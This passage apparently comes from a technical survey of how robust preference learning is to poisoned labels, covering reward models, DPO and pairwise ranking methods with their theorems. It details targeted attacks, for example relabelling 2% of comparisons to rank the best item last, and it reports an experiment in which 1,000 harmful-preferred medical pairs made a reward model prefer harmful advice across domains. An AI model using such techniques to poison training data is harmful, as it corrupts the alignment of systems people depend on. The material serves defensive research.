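| Clean data, any of the three models | 70% | 70% |
| Separate weights | 30% | 70% |
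| Shared weight with a penalised offset | 48% | 69% |
| One shared weight | 68% | 68% |

The difference comes from the Hessian. With separate weights, the group's curvature is 5,000 × 0.21 = 1,050, and one flip moves its reward difference by about 0.00095. With a shared weight, the curvature is 21,000, and one flip moves everyone's reward difference by a twentieth as much. Sharing therefore multiplies the error per flip within the group by w, the group share, but introduces the same small error for everyone else.

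The shared model has this protection because it ignores the group. The same 5,000 labels could have come from honest annotators who prefer the other response 70% of the time. In that case, the shared model would still estimate 68% for a group whose true figure is 30%, while the separate weights would give the correct estimate.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives a general result that parallels the case of separate weights. It distinguishes target damage, inside the subpopulation the attacker chose, from collateral damage outside it. It proves that, under some assumptions, learners that make local decisions cannot be defended against attacks on a subpopulation. Examples include nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case from the most similar training examples.

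When all groups share parameters, some are still easier to attack than others. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, attacked many subpopulations of the same datasets, using a single linear classifier for all of them. The adversary inserted points and could choose their features as well as their labels. When the two classes overlapped heavily, nearly all subpopulations were easy to attack. When the classes were well separated, difficulty varied with the subpopulation, especially its position. A good predictor of difficulty was the gap in fit, on the clean data, between the clean model and one that misclassifies the subpopulation. When this gap is small, the attack needs little poison.

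The running example behaves the same way. Predicting 30% where the true rate is 70% raises the loss by about 0.34 per comparison. With separate weights, this error affects only the group's 5,000 comparisons and adds about 1,700 to the total loss. A shared weight would spread the error to all 100,000 comparisons, adding about 34,000, and it would take 40,000 flips to lower the shared prediction to 30%.

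### Neural reward models

In a neural reward model, the features change during training, and the identity holds in a weaker form. Yang and colleagues show that a flip still shifts the gradient by exactly the gradient of the chosen response's reward minus that of the rejected one's. This difference is v for a linear reward, but for a neural network it depends on the current parameters, so the same flip can have different effects early and late in training. Neural DPO has an equivalent formula, with log-probabilities multiplied by β in place of rewards. The bounds on the number of flips do not apply to neural models, because the loss may have several minima and a zero gradient at θ† no longer guarantees that training ends there.

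The inverse Hessian is also harder to use in large networks, because the loss is almost flat in many directions and dividing by a curvature near zero gives meaningless answers. The usual remedies, described in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024), are to replace H with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, and to add a constant to the curvature in every direction. The result then approximates a different kind of retraining from the original. The added constant also limits the predicted movement in flat directions, where a false label can have the most effect.

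Researchers still find these approximations useful for inspecting preference data. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses them to filter out noisy comparisons and reports stronger reward models as a result. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) measures each comparison's effect on the loss over a small validation set, and stresses that the choice of that set determines what the measurement can detect. A validation set without the targeted group would give little information about damage to that group.

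In experiments, neural networks fall between models with separate weights for each group and models with shared weights. Jagielski and colleagues added 126 poisoned images to the training data of an image classifier. Its error on the targeted subpopulation reached 74%, but its accuracy elsewhere stayed close to that of a model trained without the poisoned images, almost as if the subpopulation had its own weights.

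Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found the opposite pattern in reward models. They took an open reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 26 million comparisons, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 medical comparisons that marked harmful advice as preferred to sound advice. Before fine-tuning, the model scored the harmful response higher in none of 799 test pairs. After fine-tuning, it scored the harmful response higher in 86% of the pairs from seven other domains, ranging from 55% for relationships to 100% for home safety. When the fine-tuning data was financial advice instead, the figure outside finance was 97%. The effect was weaker on general open-ended questions, at 17% after medical training and 37% after financial training.

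The overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell only from 83.8 to 78.5 after the medical training and to 79.0 after the financial training. Both damaged models still outscored an intact reward model based on Qwen3 8B, which got 77.9. As a control, Puri and Prakash fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labeled as preferred. That model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, so most of the reversal came from the content of the labels rather than from narrow training itself.

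The spread suggests that the model represents harmfulness similarly across domains, which makes u·H⁻¹v large even between medical and legal advice. But the fine-tuning data contained no honest comparisons to counteract the false ones, whereas in the running example 95,000 honest comparisons hold the shared weight at 68%. The experiment shows where damage spreads, but not what contamination rate a reward model can withstand when it trains on honest and false labels together.

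The same 1,000 pairs had less effect when used for DPO, although the linear theory treats the two methods alike. Puri and Prakash trained the underlying Llama model on them and counted how often it gave the harmful response a higher likelihood per token. The share rose from 25% to 67% with the medical pairs and 71% with the financial ones. For Qwen3 8B, it rose only from 22.5% to about 30%. These figures are not fully comparable with the reward model's, because DPO's implicit reward is the change in log-probability from the starting model, but the test used the log-probability itself.

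## Guarantees for ranking a fixed set of items

Ranking n fixed items, such as sports teams, products or chatbots, is an older problem than reward modelling, and one where it is easier to work out how much contamination a good method can withstand. Each item i has its own reward r(i), which is not a function of features, and a strength s(i) = exp(r(i)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, i beats j with probability s(i)/(s(i) + s(j)).

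The comparison graph has a point for every item and an edge between any two items that voters have compared. Let L be the number of comparisons per edge and m the average number of opponents per item. Most of the theorems below assume an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair has an edge with the same probability, independently of the others. A single ranking of all items requires a connected graph, as Fang and colleagues note, and for an Erdős–Rényi graph this means m must be somewhat larger than log n.

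A standard method for clean data is Rank Centrality, which Negahban, Oh and Shah introduced. It turns the comparisons into a random walk over the items:

1. For each compared pair, calculate the share of comparisons that each item won.
2. From item i, move to opponent j with probability equal to j's share of wins over i, divided by the largest number of opponents that any item has. Otherwise stay at i.
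3. Take the long-run fraction of time spent at each item as its estimated strength.

The random walk moves towards items that win their comparisons. If the win probabilities are exact, the fraction of time it spends at each item is proportional to that item's true strength. With clean data on an Erdős–Rényi graph, the relative error shrinks in proportion to √(log n/(mL)).

### Corrupted voters

Datar and colleagues prove that, for some sets of item strengths, a simple attack keeps the relative error of Rank Centrality above a constant times ε, the share of Byzantine voters, however many items and votes there are. In this attack, every Byzantine voter chooses the weaker item in every comparison, which requires no knowledge of the graph or of the honest votes. The constant is at most 0.004, so with 10% Byzantine voters the proven lower bound on the error is at most 0.04%.

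Their simulations show much more damage. With 200 items, 100 votes per pair and ε of about 30%, the attack made the estimated ranking almost unrelated to the true one. This is plausible given the threshold for a single pair, since 30% of voters who always choose the weaker item can reverse the result for any pair in which honest voters favor the stronger item by less than 71 to 29.

Below that level, the error from contamination grows roughly in proportion to ε. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu et al., 2015) proves an upper bound of this kind for ordinary maximum likelihood. In its setting, users are grouped by shared preferences, and the contamination comes from users the algorithm has put in the wrong group. The relative error is at most a constant times the share of misplaced users or the usual sampling error, whichever is larger. The proof makes no assumption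 about how the misplaced users vote, but it requires each user to judge a random selection of pairs. The constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

Byzantine Spectral Ranking, the method that Datar and colleagues propose, removes suspicious voters before it runs Rank Centrality:

1. For each item, draw L voters at random and have each of them compare the item with all its opponents.
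2. Divide the opponents into two sets in every possible way. For each division, calculate each voter's votes for the item against the first set minus those against the second.
3. Mark the voters whose totals lie far from the median. If there are more of them than chance would explain, discard their votes on this item.
4. Run Rank Centrality on the remaining votes.

The number of divisions doubles with each extra opponent, so a faster version handles the opponents in batches of log₂ n. It works for any ε below 1/2, provided L is at least a multiple of log n that grows as ε approaches 1/2. If h is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, the relative error is at most

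480 h^(5/2) × max(log n/L, √(log log n/log n)).

No method can tolerate a Byzantine fraction of 1/2 or more, because when half the voters are Byzantine, the learner can't tell from the data which half is honest. For a single pair with p = 0.7, the threshold was only 28.6%. It is higher here because the learner knows which votes came from the same person, and a voter who prefers the weaker item in dozens of comparisons stands out even if no single vote does.

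The guarantee is too loose to be informative for datasets of realistic size. For a million items, the bound on the relative error is above 200, whereas giving every item the same score produces an error of order one. Datar and colleagues calculate that, with the thresholds from their proof, the filter would remove nobody until n exceeded about 10²¹. Their experiments use stricter thresholds that are not covered by a proof. In those experiments, the fast version's error was about half that of Rank Centrality under the attack that hurt it most.

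Assigning voters to items at random prevents the adversary from concentrating its votes. If 2% of voters are Byzantine and 100 voters judge an item, two are Byzantine on average, and the chance of more than ten is about 6 in a million.

### Corrupted pairs

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal et al., 2020) studies an adversary who knows the true strengths and all the data. The adversary can add edges, delete them, or replace the entire record of a pair with any win rate. The remaining edges are clean. In the Byzantine setting, by contrast, every pair may have a few bad votes. With 2% Byzantine voters and 100 votes per pair, 87% of pairs contain at least one bad vote and would count as corrupted under the paper's model.

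Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons per pair, the true strengths can be identified if and only if every cut has more clean edges than corrupted edges crossing it. A cut divides the items into two sets, and an edge crosses it if it joins items in different sets.

A wrong set of strengths must overrate some items relative to the others. It predicts the wrong win rate on every edge between the items it overrates most and the rest, so its predictions disagree with the clean edges in that group. If at least half of the edges in the group are corrupted, the adversary can make all the corrupted ones agree with the wrong strengths, and the learner can't rely on a clean majority to reject them.

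Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with five items whose strengths are in the ratio 7 : 14 : 14 : 14 : 21. The graph has seven edges, three of which join the first two items to the other three. The adversary rewrites the data on those three edges so that all the data fit the strengths 14 : 28 : 8 : 8 : 12. The first item, which was the weakest, now ranks second, and the second item ranks first. The attack can't be detected from the data because they contain no inconsistency.

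On an Erdős–Rényi graph, the condition becomes a cap on each item's local contamination rate ρ, the fraction of its edges that are corrupted. If ρ is below 1/4 for every item, the strengths can be identified with high probability, and above 1/4 an adversary can prevent this. The threshold is 1/4 rather than 1/2 because only about half of an item's edges cross a cut that divides the items in half. An adversary who corrupts only crossing edges can therefore corrupt a fraction 2ρ of them, which is more than half when ρ exceeds 1/4.

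Other graphs can be much more fragile. If two dense clusters have few edges between them, an adversary can hide how the clusters compare by corrupting most of those edges, even though this affects only a tiny fraction of any item's edges. Agarwal and colleagues found that two public datasets, GIF and YouTube, contain cuts where corrupting one edge is enough to do this.

Identifiability does not provide a fast way to find the strengths. Their algorithm for that relies on cycles. On clean edges with exact win rates, the odds that i beats j equal s(i)/s(j), so the odds multiply to 1 around any cycle. If the product is clearly different from 1, at least one edge in the cycle is corrupted. The steps are:

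1. List the inconsistent cycles of at most 4 + log n/log m edges, allowing for sampling error.
2. Give each edge a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The scores must add up to at least 1 on every inconsistent cycle, and at each item to no more than the cap times its number of edges. Among all such scores, choose those with the smallest total, which is a linear program.
3. Delete the edges with scores of at least log m/(5 log n).
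4. Estimate the strengths from the remaining edges with a variant of Rank Centrality.

The proof requires ρ to be at most log m/(125 log n) for every item. If the strengths are scaled to sum to 1, their absolute errors then add up to at most a constant times h² log h √(log n/L). This is the usual rate for clean data, so the corruption increases the error by at most a constant factor. But m is less than n, so the cap on ρ never exceeds 0.8%. With 10,000 items and 100 opponents each, it is 0.4%, or less than one edge per item. According to Datar and colleagues, a slower algorithm from the same paper reaches the 1/4 threshold on denser graphs.

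The linear program did better in experiments than its proof suggests. Agarwal and colleagues simulated 50 items and corrupted between 5% and 25% of each item's edges. Their method's error stayed flat until the corruption became large, while the errors of two ordinary methods rose steadily. However, each pair had about 1,565 comparisons, which made the win rates precise enough for the cycle test.

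CURATRON applies another pair-level method to responses from language models. In Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), *CURATRON*, the starting point is the n × n table whose entry (i, j) is the log-odds that response i beats response j. For clean Bradley–Terry data this entry is r(i) − r(j), so the table has rank 2, which means that two columns determine all the others. Corrupting a few pairs adds a sparse table, one with mostly zeros. The algorithm separates the two:

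1. Estimate each pair's win rate from its repeated comparisons and convert it to log-odds.
2. Split the table into a rank-2 part and a sparse part, using a method called robust principal component analysis.
3. Convert the rank-2 part back to win rates and rank the responses by how many others they beat.

If some pairs are missing, CURATRON first fills them in by matrix completion.

The guarantee for complete data again limits how many corrupted pairs can involve any one response, this time to n/(1024μ²). Here n is the number of responses, and μ, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly they contribute to the table. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a fixed fraction of each response's pairs may be corrupted. Their formula for μ grows like √n, which would reduce the limit to less than one pair, but calculating μ from its definition supports their conclusion. If the rewards are evenly spread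 over a range, μ² is about 2 and the limit is n/2048, so even one corrupted pair per response is allowed only when there are at least 2,048 responses. For 100 responses, the theorem also requires more than a billion comparisons of each pair, mainly because of the constants in the proof.

When some pairs are missing, the theorem covers only corruptions that change a table entry by at most about 1/n times the smallest gap between two rewards, up to logarithmic factors. This excludes most reversals. In simulations with 500 items, Nguyen and colleagues corrupted about 20% of each item's pairs, and their method had lower error than maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality. But they chose the pairs at random, so the experiment does not test a concentrated attack.

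### Honest votes on chosen pairs

An adversary can also cause damage without falsifying any outcomes, by influencing which pairs are compared. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (Lee, Makur and Singh, 2026) starts from an Erdős–Rényi graph and lets the adversary raise the probability of any edge. The same pattern arises without a human adversary when a data collector adds new items halfway through and the old ones remain overrepresented.

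Extra honest data can harm Rank Centrality because the method divides every move by the largest number of opponents any item has. Giving a few items many extra opponents therefore slows the walk everywhere else. The spectral gap measures how quickly the walk stops depending on its starting point. Lee and colleagues prove that if this gap stays above a constant and no item's edges are too unevenly spread over its opponents, the error is again proportional to √(log n/(mL)).

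They bound the largest error in any single strength, relative to the largest strength. This matters for targeted attacks because the average error can be small even when the estimate for one item is badly wrong.

If the spectral gap is too small, giving overrepresented edges less weight can increase it. The algorithm chooses weights that make the graph as well connected as possible, up to a factor of about two, and then runs Rank Centrality with them. The error returns to the rate for uniform sampling if m is at least of order √n. In simulations with up to 135 items in three unevenly sampled blocks, reweighting kept the spectral gap roughly constant and reduced the error. *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had earlier combined reweighting with maximum likelihood, a method that needs at most about log² n times the optimal number of comparisons.

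None of this helps against false labels. Reweighting depends only on which pairs were compared, so it gives honest and false votes on the same pair the same weight.

### Spending the whole budget on one item

A close equivalent of the running example for ranking has 40 items and 128 comparisons of each of the 780 pairs, or 99,840 in total. Each item takes part in 4,992 comparisons, so its group share is w = 2/40 = 5%. Suppose honest voters prefer item A to each of the others 70% of the time, and the others are about equally good.

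An adversary with ε = 2% can relabel about 1,997 comparisons. If it relabels only A's wins, then ρ = 40% for A, and A's share of wins falls from 70% to 30%. A's fitted reward goes from 0.85 above the others to 0.85 below them, so the best item is ranked last. Relabeling half as many comparisons, 1% of the total, would make A look average.

The attack barely lowers overall accuracy, because only A's 39 pairs change order and the other 95% of pairs are still ranked correctly. The CURATRON theorem bounds the share of correctly ranked pairs, so a ranking that puts the best item last could still count as accurate.

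Each guarantee excludes the attack by assumption:

| Result | What limits the attack | Limit for item A in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Datar and colleagues | Random assignment of voters | About 2% of A's votes |
| Agarwal and colleagues, identifiability | Cap on corrupted pairs per item | 9 of A's 39 pairs |
| Agarwal and colleagues, linear program | Cap on corrupted pairs per item | Less than one pair |
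| Nguyen and colleagues | Cap on corrupted pairs per item | Less than one pair |
| Lee and colleagues | No false outcomes | No votes |

The attack alters votes in all 39 of A's pairs. Under random assignment, the same 2% of bad votes would reduce A's lead only from 0.85 to 0.78, even without filtering.

Without a cap on corruption per item, the overall fraction of corrupted pairs that can be tolerated shrinks towards zero as the number of items, n, grows. Corrupting half of one item's pairs can make its strength unidentifiable, and when every pair has been compared, that half is only 1/n of all pairs, or 2.5% for 40 items and 0.1% for 1,000. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) object more generally, in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, that guarantees against restricted adversaries do not protect against unrestricted ones.

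A per-item cap is therefore an assumption about the attacker that the learner cannot enforce after the data arrive, but the data collector can implement random assignment.

### What carries over to reward models

Chatbot leaderboards fit this setting. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model on average. In reward-model data, if each prompt–response pair counts as an item, it typically appears in only one comparison, so N items have N/2 comparisons. But estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons.

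The comparison graph then consists of isolated edges, so the linear program has no cycles to check, and there are no opponents on which to compare voters. A win rate based on one vote is 0 or 1, so its log-odds are infinite and CURATRON's table cannot be built. The cut condition still applies, but the cut between two responses has only one edge, so a single false label reverses their order.

A reward model has to rely on features instead of the comparison graph. With features, all comparisons help estimate the same weights, so the model can score responses that nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues also argue for comparing responses to different prompts, which would connect some of the isolated edges.

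In the linear case, the coverage constant ξ plays exactly the role that connectivity plays in ranking a fixed set of items. With fixed items, the average outer product of the feature difference x equals the Laplacian of the comparison graph divided by the number of comparisons. The Laplacian's eigenvalues measure connectivity. The constant ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product, excluding the direction that adds a constant to every reward. In the 40-item example, ξ is 2/39, or about 0.05. It is close to zero when few edges join two clusters of items, just as it is for a reward model when few comparisons test some combination of features.

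An equivalent of the per-item cap is harder to state for a reward model, which has no fixed list of items. A cap on ρ would have to hold for every topic, language or type of user that an adversary might target. If the data collector can assign annotators to prompts at random, the cap holds on average for any such group. NVIDIA's dataset lacked this protection across vendors because one vendor labelled all the multilingual comparisons.

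## Guarantees for reward models that score responses by their features

When the reward is linear in the features, two constants determine how far contamination can move the fitted weights θ.

The coverage constant ξ is small when the compared responses rarely differ much in some combination of features. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of x xᵀ, where x is the difference between the two responses' features. With d features, there are d eigenvalues, and they add up to the average squared length of x. So if no x is longer than 1, ξ is at most 1/d.

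The curvature constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences that the model allows. When γ is small, a slight change in the win rate corresponds to a large change in reward. For reward differences between −B and B,

γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)),

so 1/γ is about 5 for B = 1, 22 for B = 3 and 150 for B = 5.

### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Mandal and colleagues let the adversary rewrite features as well as labels, which makes extreme outliers possible again. Their remedy is trimmed maximum likelihood. It looks for the weights that best explain some fraction 1 − ε of the data and ignores the comparisons that fit worst. Finding the best subset exactly is computationally hard in general, so their algorithm alternates between choosing a subset and fitting it:

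1. Split the data at random into three equal parts.
2. On the first part, estimate the average of x xᵀ with a method that tolerates corrupted records.
3. Use this estimate to whiten the second part, which means rescaling the feature differences so that clean ones spread equally in all directions. Then filter out records that distort the spread.
4. Start with all weights at zero. Keep the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons whose labels are most probable under the current weights, refit the weights to those, and repeat until the log-likelihood improves by less than ε².
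5. Choose a policy with the fitted reward and the third part, using an existing method for reinforcement learning from corrupted data.

Steps 2 and 3 are there because the alternation in step 4 has a guarantee only when the features are clean. The learner must supply ε.

Suppose all the comparisons are between the same two responses, honest annotators prefer the better one 70% of the time (a reward difference of 0.85), and the learner trims the worst-fitting 10% of the comparisons. Once the fitted reward difference is positive, the trimming removes only votes for the worse response, because those votes fit worst.

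| What the adversary does | Labels for better and worse response | Ordinary fit | Trimmed fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 to 30 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Relabels 10% to favour the worse response | 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Relabels 10% to favour the better response | 80 to 20 | 1.39 | 2.08 |

Trimming helps when the adversary makes the better response look worse. But it also discards honest minority votes, so it overestimates the difference between the responses when the data are clean, and it increases the error when the adversary exaggerates that difference.

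The starting point matters too. With all weights at zero, every label has probability 1/2, so all subsets of the right size fit equally well. Suppose the adversary has relabelled 15% of the comparisons, leaving 55 votes for the better response and 45 for the worse one. If the first trim happens to remove 15 votes for the better response, the refit uses 40 votes to 45 and the algorithm stops at −0.12, which has the wrong sign. The ordinary fit is still positive at 0.20. Breaking ties at random makes this failure unlikely in a large dataset.

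When there are many features, the proof weighs the corrupted comparisons that survive trimming, which pull the fitted weights away from the true ones, against the honest comparisons, which pull them back. The honest comparisons pull more strongly the further the weights are from the truth and the better the honest data cover that direction. The adversary can overwrite εN of the N honest records, and trimming can discard another εN. In the proof, these losses reduce the available coverage from ξ/4 to ξ/4 − ε, which is positive only if ξ > 4ε. The theorem leaves a margin by requiring ξ ≥ 5ε.

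If that holds and N is large enough for chance errors to be negligible, the distance between the fitted and the true weights is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

C · (ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))),

where L bounds the length of the features and C is an unspecified constant. The error is thus roughly proportional to ε/ξ. The square-root term grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε, which is why the paper summarises the rate as ε^(1−o(1)), but it is not small. At ε = 2% and δ = 5% it multiplies the error by 12, and with L = 1 the other term multiplies it by a further 7.4.

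The condition ξ ≥ 5ε is hard to meet in high dimensions. With features scaled so that L = 1, ξ is at most 1/d, so ε can be at most 1/(5d). At a contamination rate of 2%, the theorem applies to at most 10 features. With 4,096 features, the width of the last layer in many language models with 8 billion parameters, the theorem applies only if fewer than five records in 100,000 are corrupted.

### The missing curvature factor

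The factor exp(2L) corrects an error in the paper's 2024 preprint. Zhou and colleagues found that the preprint's proof reversed an inequality. The proof needed a lower bound on the slope of the logistic function but used 1/4, the maximum slope, which occurs only when two responses have equal rewards. They concluded that the correct bound for the same algorithm contains a factor 1/γ.

Mandal and colleagues published the paper at the AISTATS conference in May 2025, and the current version dates from July 2026. Its proof uses e^(−2L)/4 as the lower bound on the slope, which produces the factor exp(2L) in the theorem. The revision is therefore consistent with the criticism, although the summary of results at the start of the paper still omits this factor from the rate.

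The new factor may also be too small. The proof assumes that reward differences are at most L, which is true if the weight vector has length 1 or less. But the algorithm searches over weights of length up to √(Hd), where H is the number of steps in a trajectory, or 1 if a whole response counts as one action. With H = 1, L = 1 and d = 100 features, reward differences can reach 10. 1/γ is then about 22,000, while the proof allows for about 30.

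The dependence on ξ is also less certain than the theorem implies. The last line of the proof contains a term of order ε/ξ² that the theorem omits and that dominates when coverage is poor. A supporting lemma requires ξ to be at least of order ε log(1/ε), which is stricter than ξ ≥ 5ε once ε is small enough. These discrepancies do not show that the method fails, but the safest reading of the theorem is that the error is proportional to ε, up to slowly growing factors, when coverage is good and the range of rewards is small.

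### Ordinary maximum likelihood when only labels are false

If the adversary can change labels but not features, trimming turns out to be unnecessary for a guarantee of this kind. Zhou and colleagues analyse ordinary maximum likelihood with a cap on the length of the weights, under adaptive label corruption. With uniform coverage and n comparisons, the error in the weights is at most a constant times

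ε/(γξ) + (1/(γξ)) √(log(1/δ)/n).

The proof starts from g, the gradient of the average contaminated loss at the true weights. On clean data, g would differ from zero only by sampling noise. Feature differences have length at most 1 here, so each false label changes g by at most 1/n, and all εn false labels change it by at most ε. Once n is at least 8 log(d/δ)/ξ, the loss has curvature of at least γξ/2 in every direction, so its minimum lies within a small multiple of ‖g‖/(γξ) of the true weights. With clean features, there are no extreme outliers for trimming to remove.

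Collecting more data shrinks only the second term of the bound. Chance errors in honest labels average out, but the adversary controls a fixed fraction of the labels, so doubling the dataset also doubles the number it can corrupt. The estimate can therefore converge to the wrong weights. If the adversary could corrupt only a fixed number of labels, ε and the resulting bias would shrink toward zero as the dataset grew.

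For a single pair of responses, ξ is 1 and the slope at the true reward difference is p(1 − p). The first term of the bound then matches, up to a constant, the error of about ε/(p(1 − p)) from counting votes.

Without uniform coverage ξ can be zero, and no bound on the weights themselves is possible beyond the cap. Zhou and colleagues then bound a data-weighted error, which is essentially the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward differences over the comparisons in the dataset. It is at most a constant times

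√ε/γ + (1/γ) √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

plus a small term from regularisation. The bound no longer depends on ξ, but its contamination term is of order √ε, which at ε = 2% is seven times as large as ε.

The square root arises because the adversary can choose which labels to change. Suppose that a feature is involved in only slightly fewer than 2% of the comparisons. An adversary with ε = 2% can replace all of their labels with coin tosses. No estimator can then distinguish a weight of B from a weight of −B, so for one of the two its error is at least B on these comparisons. Even if it makes no error on the others, its root-mean-square error is at least about B√0.02, or 0.14B. In general, no estimator can avoid a root-mean-square error of order √ε against such an adversary.

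The bias is larger if the learner also corrects for random flips. When the flip rate f is known, the correction in Zhou and colleagues' loss multiplies the effect of each label by 1/(1 − 2f), including false labels that the adversary adds after the random flips.

### Pessimism and partial coverage

A small data-weighted error does not guarantee a good policy, because training favours responses with high estimated reward, and these may lie in directions that the data barely cover. Under uniform coverage, a greedy learner, which maximises the estimated reward, gets an expected reward that falls short of the best possible by at most twice the error in the weights.

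When coverage is only partial, Zhou and colleagues use pessimism:

1. Form a confidence set of all weights whose data-weighted distance from the estimate is at most Γ, the error bound from the previous theorem.
2. Rate each policy by the lowest expected reward that any weights in the set assign to it, relative to a fixed reference policy.
3. Choose the policy with the highest rating.

The reference policy is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

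In the earlier example, 10,000 comparisons test only feature A and 100 test only feature B. Suppose annotators still prefer the response with more of A 70% of the time, but now prefer the response with more of B only 30% of the time. An adversary relabels 40 of B's comparisons, 0.4% of the dataset, which raises B's fitted win rate to 70%. Both features now have a fitted weight of 0.85, so a greedy learner rewards B as much as A. With γ = 0.21, the slope at that reward difference, and the unspecified constant set to 1, Γ is about 0.30. The confidence set then allows an error of 0.30 in A's weight and 3.0 in B's. A's lowest possible weight is 0.55 and B's is negative, so a pessimistic learner favours A and avoids B.

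Pessimism keeps the learner from choosing a policy because of a reward estimate that few comparisons support. The learner can still underrate a good policy if the data contain little information about the directions in feature space that this policy uses. The guarantee therefore requires coverage only of the policy that one wants to match. Zhou and colleagues measure this coverage with the relative condition number κ. It is the largest ratio, over all directions in feature space, of how much that policy's responses differ from the reference policy's to how much the responses in the data differ from each other. The loss in expected reward is then at most 2√3 · Γ · √(dκ), which makes the contamination term proportional to √ε/γ.

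DPO has no comparable penalty for uncertainty. In the example, it would make responses with feature B more likely. Contaminated labels could in principle lead DPO to any policy in its class, so the bound contains the largest relative condition number over the whole class, which is often much larger. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard DPO cannot avoid this dependence.

A drawback of pessimism is that the learner needs an upper bound on ε to set Γ. If that bound is too low, the true weights may lie outside the confidence set, and the guarantee would then no longer hold. A bound that is too high keeps the learner closer to the reference policy than necessary.

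Mandal and colleagues also use pessimism when coverage is partial, and their adversary can still rewrite features. Their confidence set contains the weights that make the data nearly as probable as the fitted weights do. To allow for contamination, they widen the permitted gap in average log-likelihood by 6εH√d, which does not shrink with more data. They search this set for the least favourable reward.

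If the search gets only the value of each candidate reward from an existing reinforcement learning method, the final loss is of order ε^(1/4), or 0.38 at ε = 2% before other factors. The search calls that method on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ times, which is more than 10 billion for H = 1, 10 features and ε = 2%. A new method that also returns the direction in which to move reduces the loss to order √ε and the number of calls to order 1/ε, but it requires a further coverage condition on the average features of the target policy's responses.

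The same pattern holds when several agents each have their own preferences. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, fit one trimmed reward model per agent and look for an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The loss is nearly linear in ε with uniform coverage and of order √ε when the data cover only an equilibrium and single-agent deviations from it.

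### General function classes

All these theorems assume that rewards or log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Square χPO*, but they assume a weaker adversary. Their algorithm, SquareχPO, changes DPO in two ways.

SquareχPO first replaces the usual logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference probability and the label, known as the Brier score. If the model gave a label a probability of 1%, the logarithmic loss is 4.6 and the squared loss is 0.98. The squared loss never exceeds 1, which limits how much a false label can add to the loss.

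The other change comes from an earlier method, χPO, and provides the pessimism that DPO lacks. DPO derives the reward from log(π/π₀), where π is the fitted policy and π₀ the starting one, and χPO uses π/π₀ + log(π/π₀) instead. With the extra term, a large departure from the starting policy requires a larger difference in fitted reward. If one response's fitted reward is 4.6β higher than that of a response whose probability stays the same, DPO makes the first response 100 times as likely as before, while χPO makes it only about 4.2 times as likely.

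The theorem requires that the policy class contain the optimal policy for the regularised objective, and that the rewards implied by the policies be bounded. It needs coverage of only the target policy. For a finite class Π and true rewards between 0 and R, the loss is at most a constant times

K · (√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √ε).

K is the product of e^(2R), a measure of how well the starting policy covers the target, and the bound on implied rewards divided by R. An iterated version of the algorithm handles cyclic preferences, which the Bradley–Terry model rules out, but it needs broader coverage.

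*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) keeps the algorithm and improves the analysis, which reduces the contamination term from √ε to ε. At realistic contamination rates, this can bring the bound on the loss below the largest possible loss. With R = 1, ε = 2%, unlimited data, and the other factors at their smallest value of 1, the largest possible loss is 1, the older bound is 1.04, and the newer bound is 0.15. With R = 3, even the newer bound is 8, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 3.

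This improvement is consistent with the example in which no estimator could do better than √ε, because the adversaries differ. Weng and colleagues assume a form of Huber contamination in which each label independently has probability ε of coming from the adversary's distribution. Contamination therefore shifts each preference probability by at most ε, so the root-mean-square shift is also at most ε. An adaptive adversary can instead shift the probability by up to 1 on a fraction ε of the comparisons, which makes the root-mean-square shift as large as √ε. The linear rate thus depends on assuming that the adversary cannot concentrate its labels on one topic or group.

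SquareχPO also assumes clean prompts and responses. Nika and colleagues say they know of no corruption-robust maximum likelihood method for rewards beyond generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. None of these theorems gives a guarantee for a neural reward model trained on data in which the adversary can rewrite the responses.

### Proved limits and conjectures

The table compares the contamination terms, which remain no matter how much data the learner collects. It omits constants and logarithmic factors. "Weights" means the distance between fitted and true weights, and "policy" means the loss in expected reward.

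| Method | Adversary | What may be corrupted | Coverage assumption | Contamination term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, trimmed maximum likelihood | Sees the data, picks records | Features and labels | All directions, ξ ≥ 5ε | Weights: e^(2L) ε^(1−o(1))/ξ |
| Mandal and colleagues, search by values | Sees the data, picks records | Features and labels | Target policy | Policy: ε^(1/4) |
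| Mandal and colleagues, search by directions | Sees the data, picks records | Features and labels | Target policy, with a further condition on its average features | Policy: √ε |
| Zhou and colleagues, maximum likelihood | Sees the data, picks comparisons | Labels | All directions | Weights: ε/(γξ) |
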